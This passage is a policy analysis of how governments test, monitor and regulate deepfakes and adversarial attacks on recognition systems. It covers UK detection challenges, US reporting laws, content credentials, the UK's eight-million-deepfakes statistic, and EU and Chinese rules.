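The British government's first Deepfake Detection Challenge began on May 1, 2024, with a briefing for more than 150 people, according to *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) by the Accelerated Capability Environment, a government innovation unit. The unit, the Home Office, the science ministry and the Alan Turing Institute organised the challenge, which ended with a showcase in London that July.

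The same organisers announced a second challenge for January 5–30, 2026. It combined benchmark tests with a live, scenario-based event, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Microsoft hosted the four-day live event, which drew more than 350 participants, including INTERPOL and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to The Paypers' *UK government develops deepfake detection evaluation framework*. Teams had to separate real from fake media under time pressure, in cases linked to national security and public safety.

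On February 5, 2026, the government announced a framework for evaluating detectors against fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without consent. Its case study *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, published two weeks later, says that the results will set new standards for industry "once complete", so there were no results yet. The government's claim that the framework is a world first needs qualifying, because NIST had been testing media-forensics software for years.

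The challenge may have been more useful for bringing people together than for measuring detectors. When a member of parliament asked whether the Home Office would repeat it, the minister Jess Phillips pointed to the contact it had created between policy teams, operational users and the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026). A police officer who has tried a detector under pressure learns things that error rates don't measure, such as whether its explanations are useful, but a buyer still needs error rates to choose between two products.

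### Programmes in other countries

Singapore's national AI programme ran a five-month Trusted Media Challenge in 2021 and later released 4,380 fake and 2,563 real videos from it. The winning detectors did better than ordinary people in a user study. This is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' finding that detectors fell short of trained forensic analysts.

Researchers at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences helped organise the Audio Deep Synthesis Detection challenges of 2022 and 2023. In one track, some teams produced fake speech and others tried to detect it, much as in NIST's later programme.

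The European Union has mostly funded tools, such as the vera.ai project's software that helps journalists check pictures, video and sound. France comes closer to testing products in use. Since 2021 its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has had a certification scheme for remote identity checks, in which evaluators try to defeat the service. A bank can see from the certificate that a service passed, but not how often the attacks succeeded.

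### Comparing the designs

| Programme | Who makes the attacks | Can they adapt to the system? | Public results | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Researchers | Yes | Tools, data and papers | Research models |
| SABER | A red team | That is the aim | None on its programme page | Military vehicles close to deployment |
| NIST face test | NIST, from stored pictures | No | Error rates of named algorithms | Developers' prototypes |
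| NIST GenAI | Competing teams | Between rounds | Text only, from the 2024 pilot | Submitted detectors |
| UK challenge, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Pending in February 2026 | Tools from British and foreign suppliers |

The main advantage of the NIST tests over academic ones is independence. Academic developers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defences, and often choose weak ones. Developers who took part in the NIST tests submitted their software and received a score on pictures they had never seen. NIST also published the developers' names, whereas Wang and colleagues did not say which car had failed their stop-sign test.

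Official tests account for adaptive attackers less well than the best academic work does. The face test uses a stored collection of masks and printed photographs that isn't adapted to the algorithm being tested, so a low error rate is similar to a high score against fixed attacks on CIFAR-10. It shows that the software handles known tricks, which is useful when most fraudsters use them, but a determined attacker would look for another.

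An adaptive red team would address this, but a detailed account of how it succeeded would also help attackers. NIST partly solved this problem in the face test by publishing error rates for every type of attack but naming only the types that several developers could already detect. SABER or the British framework could do the same, which would let outsiders see how serious the weaknesses are without learning how to exploit them.

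## How governments monitor and regulate new media technologies

Governments also follow media technologies that they don't test. Regulators and intelligence services ask experts about emerging technologies, legislatures order reports, security agencies warn companies, and the European Union and China have passed binding rules. Nearly all of this work concerns synthetic media, meaning pictures, sound, video or text made wholly or partly by AI. The main worry is that it will deceive people. Adversarial examples, which cause recognition systems to make errors, are rarely addressed. The clearest exception is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act.

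### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of technologies that may matter later. In the UK, the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications do this together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Synthetic Media* (2024) looks three to five years ahead. DRCF staff read published research, interviewed people from government, companies, universities and civil society, and held workshops with experts from each regulator. They then wrote five fictional scenarios, each describing a future that some interviewees found plausible.

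| Scenario | Labelling and detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Media literacy makes up for weak technology | Patchy | People grow careful, but automated identity checks stay vulnerable |
| Successful mitigation | Used everywhere | Fakes do less harm, but people trust anything without a label |
| Stagnation | Little used | Harms stay much as they are |
| Erosion of trust | Inconsistent | People avoid useful content as well as harmful content |
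| Insufficient mitigation | Patchy, with little public education | Fraud and disinformation spread |

Most interviewees expected synthetic media to become cheaper and harder to recognise. They thought voice cloning was more advanced than video generation, which needs more computing power, but that video might catch up. Several worried more about large volumes of crude fakes than about a few sophisticated ones.

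Interviewees in the paper expected fraudsters to use generated faces and voices more often against the liveness checks used to verify identity as the tools became cheaper. They also said that companies may respond by asking customers for more personal data, and that small firms may be unable to afford the best checks.

The first scenario is the closest to adversarial examples, because people in it can recognise fakes that software misses. But DRCF describes automated detection as an arms race in which detectors must improve as generators do. That description leaves out a forger who keeps the same generator and attacks the detector, as Carlini and Farid did.

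The paper is weak evidence as a forecast. It summarises opinions and gives none of its scenarios a probability, so no later event could prove one wrong. It is useful for planning, since a regulator can ask whether its powers would be adequate in each scenario. The four regulators committed only to following the technology, talking to experts and considering synthetic media in their own work. The data protection regulator, the ICO, has since published its own chapter, *Synthetic media and its identification and detection*, which points out that developers may train generators on people's biometric data.

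The Canadian Security Intelligence Service held a workshop whose report includes the chapter *Finding Signals in the Synthetic*. The chapter covers biometrics and data poisoning, so it is more relevant to attacks on recognition systems than most official papers on deepfakes. The speakers took part anonymously, and the service states that the report is neither an analysis nor its official position. Anonymity may have made the speakers more candid, but it prevents readers from judging their expertise.

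A separate Canadian intelligence analysis concluded that violent extremists with limited capabilities are more likely to turn to hoaxes than those able to carry out direct attacks, according to CKPG Today's *AI-generated hoaxes pose a ‘persistent threat’ to public safety*. Deepfakes would make it harder for the authorities to decide which threats to deal with first. Such hoaxes would exploit officials' judgement, so a more robust classifier would not necessarily help.

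### Reports that US law requires

Congress can order an agency to study a technology by a deadline, as it did for deepfakes in the defence act for 2020. The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days from December 20, 2019 (until June 17, 2020) to report to the intelligence committees on the possible effects of deepfakes on national security and their use by foreign governments.

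The act also requires the director to notify Congress of deepfake campaigns aimed at US elections or domestic politics. According to FindLaw's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*, this duty applies only if the campaign can be attributed to a foreign government, a body affiliated with one, or a foreign individual. An anonymous campaign could therefore do damage before the director has to notify Congress. The act also established a prize competition for detection technology. The competition was worth $5 million, according to C4ISRNET's *A new $5M competition to help the Pentagon detect deepfakes* (2019).

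The director's report had to be unclassified, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), but the act only required the director to deliver it to the committees, not to publish it. Miller asked the director's office for a copy in *Deepfakes*, a freedom-of-information request on the website MuckRock. The answer was due on January 9, 2023, two and a half years after the report's deadline, and MuckRock listed the request as awaiting a response. The director may well have delivered the report on time, but outsiders could not easily check.

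Miller also asked for updates under subsection (d) of the same provision. In the current code, subsection (d) contains the definitions, which used to be in subsection (e), so Congress has removed a subsection, apparently the one on updates.

The defence act for 2021 went further by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to report on digital forgery technology every year for five years, and the Defence Department to study how forgeries could be used against service members and their families. Yearly reports suit a fast-changing technology better than a single report, but neither requirement gives anyone a reason to build a better detector.

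The U.S. Congress' *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), or IOGAN Act, tries to produce better detectors by directing the National Science Foundation to support research on fakes. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9202*, the research subjects include forensic tools, watermarks, and the public's understanding of manipulated content and reactions to it. BillTrack50 reports that the act also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support work on measurements and standards, and requires the two agencies to report jointly on whether partnerships with companies could help detect fakes.

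"Adversarial" in the act's title refers to generative adversarial networks, not to adversarial examples. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes pictures and a second classifies pictures as real or generated. Training them against each other improves both. Many newer generators are diffusion models, which work differently, but the act also covers comparable techniques developed later.

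None of these laws clearly covers adversarial attacks on recognition systems. According to C4ISRNET, the government defines a deepfake as altered media that shows something that doesn't exist or didn't happen. A photograph of a panda altered so that a network classifies it as a gibbon doesn't clearly fit that definition, because it still shows a real panda. Research under the IOGAN Act could still include making deepfake detectors robust to such attacks, since detectors are of little use if any forger can fool them.

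### Security warnings and content credentials

Security agencies can publish advice much faster than a legislature can pass a law, but companies are free to ignore it. In September 2023 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an 18-page paper, *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*. According to The Washington Times (2023), the agencies had seen only limited signs of significant deepfake use by states such as Russia and China, but expected deepfakes to become more frequent and sophisticated.

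The agencies were mainly concerned about criminals who impersonate executives, damage a company's reputation or use fake messages to get into its networks. In one case the newspaper reported, $243,000 was stolen after the head of a British energy company thought he was on the phone with his boss at the German parent firm. No recognition system was involved, and calling the boss back on his usual number would probably have stopped the theft. According to the paper, however, criminals may also impersonate customers to get into their accounts, which can mean fooling a face or voice check.

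The agencies recommended detection software and archives of genuine media for comparison. The advice about archives has held up better. Chandra and colleagues later found that detectors often fail on fakes already in circulation, but an original recording remains useful evidence however good the fakes become.

In January 2025 the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada and the UK published guidance on content credentials, which record where a file came from. In a simple case they work as follows:

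1. A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the picture.
2. It signs the hash and a record of the picture's origin with a secret key.
3. A viewer's software computes the hash again and uses a public key to check the signature.

Content credentials include a signed hash of the image, which no longer matches if someone changes a single pixel by one brightness level. They can therefore reveal an invisible adversarial perturbation, provided that the attacker adds it after signing and the recogniser's operator checks the credentials. The check works without knowledge of the attack, and an adaptive attacker can't use gradients to get around it.

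The protection from signed credentials has large gaps. If an attacker holds an adversarial patch in front of a camera, the camera signs a genuine photograph of the patch. Harmless compression also changes a picture's hash, so the credentials no longer match unless the compression program signs the result. Most importantly, an attacker can submit a file with no credentials, and a website can't reject such files while most ordinary pictures lack them.

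Some provenance records are held separately from the file, which DRCF says makes them harder to remove than a watermark. But the leading standard, C2PA, also lets programs store the record inside the file, where a website may delete it on upload. The 2025 guidance therefore recommends combining the record with a watermark and a fingerprint of the content, so that software can find a lost record.

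### Market studies and export controls

*Deepfake detection technology*, a study by the UK's science ministry, used published research, interviews and a list of suppliers to examine who sells deepfake detectors. CoinGeek reports that the study found 59 independent suppliers worldwide in 2025, 23 of them headquartered in the US and seven in the UK. Their average funding was £25 million, but many were still in the earliest funding rounds, so a few well-funded companies probably account for much of the money.

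The study also looked at what holds back demand for deepfake detection. According to Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*, suppliers find it unclear how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to deepfakes, and platforms are waiting to see what happens. This evidence needs some caution because suppliers would benefit from rules that forced platforms to buy their products. The number of companies also doesn't show whether their detectors resist attacks, since even a thriving industry's products could all fail against the same perturbation.

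Governments use export controls to limit who may obtain a technology. In November 2018 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on which emerging technologies it should control. The candidates included computer vision, speech recognition, voice cloning, deepfakes, and technology for recognising people by face or voice. The notice imposed no controls, but in January 2020 the department restricted exports of certain software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite images. Later that year China added speech synthesis and speech recognition technologies to its list of restricted exports.

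Export controls on recognition technology are meant to keep it from rivals and do nothing to make it reliable. They are also a poor way to restrict adversarial attacks, because US export rules generally exempt published software. Projected gradient descent, a common attack method, can be written as a single equation, and anyone can download an implementation.

### The estimate of eight million deepfakes

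UK ministers and officials often support their work on deepfakes by citing the statistic that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. They have stated this with more certainty over time, though the number has not changed.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| About February 2025 | UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* | "a projected eight million will be shared" |
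| February 5, 2026 | UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* | "estimated to have been shared" |
| Later in February 2026 | UK government case study on the detection challenge | "around eight million deepfakes were shared" |

The first date comes from Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’*, which described the case study as new. Nobody could have counted the deepfakes of 2025 by then, because the year had barely begun. The case study gives no source or method for the number, and doesn't explain whether the number counts separate files or every share.

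The figure for 2023 probably comes from DeepMedia, which develops deepfake detectors. Reuters reported in May 2023 that DeepMedia expected people to share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide that year. If that is the source, the starting figure was also a forecast, made by a company that benefits when the problem looks large.

The increase from 500,000 to eight million is exactly 16-fold, which is how much a number grows in two years if it doubles every six months. Somebody may therefore have taken the 2023 forecast and assumed a constant rate of doubling, though the government hasn't confirmed this. The same calculation would have given about 3.2 million with a doubling time of nine months, and two million with twelve months.

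Other figures don't resolve this because they measure different things. TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) gives at least 95,820 deepfake videos for 2023, about a fifth of the UK's starting figure, but excludes audio deepfakes. In a survey reported in Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences*, 43% of people aged 16 and over believed they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. Some of them will have mistaken real videos for fakes, and other respondents will have seen fakes without noticing.

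Deepfakes have very likely become much more common, since the tools are cheaper and easier to use. But the figure of eight million is a projection that officials later repeated as fact, so it can't show that the number rose 16-fold. It is also a poor measure of attacks on recognition systems, because a fake that thousands of people share as a joke may not threaten any security system, and one injected video can be enough to open a fraudulent bank account.

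### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

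This is a rare case of a law that names the attack itself. But many of the recognition systems that researchers have attacked fall outside the article:

| System | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software that identifies people at a distance from camera footage | Yes, where the act permits its use |
| A face check that only confirms a customer's claimed identity | Not under the act's biometric category |
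| A detector that police use to judge whether a recording is reliable evidence | Probably |
| A traffic-sign reader in a car | Not directly; vehicle rules apply |
| A website's filter for forbidden pictures | Generally not |
| A military drone's vision system | No, if its use is exclusively military |

The most striking exclusion is simple identity checks, which fraudsters attack with injected video. The EU had reason to exclude them, because a check that a customer agrees to threatens privacy less than a camera that identifies passers-by. The act ranks systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights, rather than by how much attackers want to fool them.

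For systems that the article does cover, "appropriate" is vague. The act sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't require testing with an adaptive attack. Suppose a provider reports 75% robust accuracy against AutoAttack and an outsider's new attack lowers this to 60%. The article doesn't establish whether either figure is high enough. The EU expects technical standards to supply the details, but the complaint by Vassilev and colleagues in NIST's guide suggests that the people writing them will have few comparable test results to work from.

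One advantage of a flexibly worded general duty is that a regulator can ask for protection against patches, loudspeakers or virtual cameras where those are the likely threats. A law requiring resistance to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 would have pushed companies towards a laboratory benchmark that few real attackers care about.

Companies do not yet have to comply with the EU's duties on high-risk AI systems. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote face identification, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as lifts. Systems already on the market before these dates are largely exempt until their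 design changes significantly, so some that are vulnerable to adversarial attacks could stay in use for years.

### Labels for synthetic media

The AI Act's labelling rules, in Article 50, apply to many more companies. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial, though the duties are lighter for art and satire. As originally passed, the act applied these rules from August 2, 2026.

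The act defines a deepfake as content that would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. An adversarial example usually falls outside this definition because a person sees what is really there. For example, a person looking at the altered photograph of a red traffic light that made PaliGemma 2 answer "go" would still see a red light.

China's labelling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. They require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They also make platforms check what users upload:

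| What the platform finds | Label it must add |
|---|---|
| A hidden label | Generated by AI |
| No hidden label, but the user declares the content to be generated | Possibly generated by AI |
| Neither, but other traces of generation | Suspected of being generated by AI |

The three levels are sensible because a signal from the generator is better evidence than a detector's estimate. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

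Both systems work best for people who don't intend to deceive. Most of the experts DRCF interviewed doubted that watermarks would become the main way of identifying synthetic media, because malicious users can choose a generator that adds none or remove the mark by compressing the file. EU and Chinese lawmakers have still relied on machine-readable marks. A mark can be worthwhile if it covers the harmless majority of generated media and leaves investigators with fewer files to examine. The danger is that people come to trust anything without a label, as in DRCF's second scenario.

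Platforms have to rely on detectors for unmarked files. *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that critics consider such detection reactive, inaccurate and often unreliable. China's third category depends on detection, so a forger who perturbs a file to fool the platform's detector could avoid the label. Software that detects watermarks is also a recognition system, so an attacker may be able to hide a mark with a perturbation, or add a false one to a genuine video to discredit it.

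The UK has no general duty to label deepfakes, and the Online Safety Act doesn't require platforms to use watermarks, provenance records or labels. MLex's *Deepfake detection needs mix of measures, platforms told in UK watchdog report* (2025) reports that Ofcom, the communications regulator, examined these tools and found none sufficient on its own. Ofcom also warned against leaving detection to users.

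According to CoinGeek, creating or requesting a deepfake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent has been a crime in the UK since February 6, 2026. The law applies even if an adversarial perturbation hides the image from every detector, though the perturbation may make the offender harder to find.
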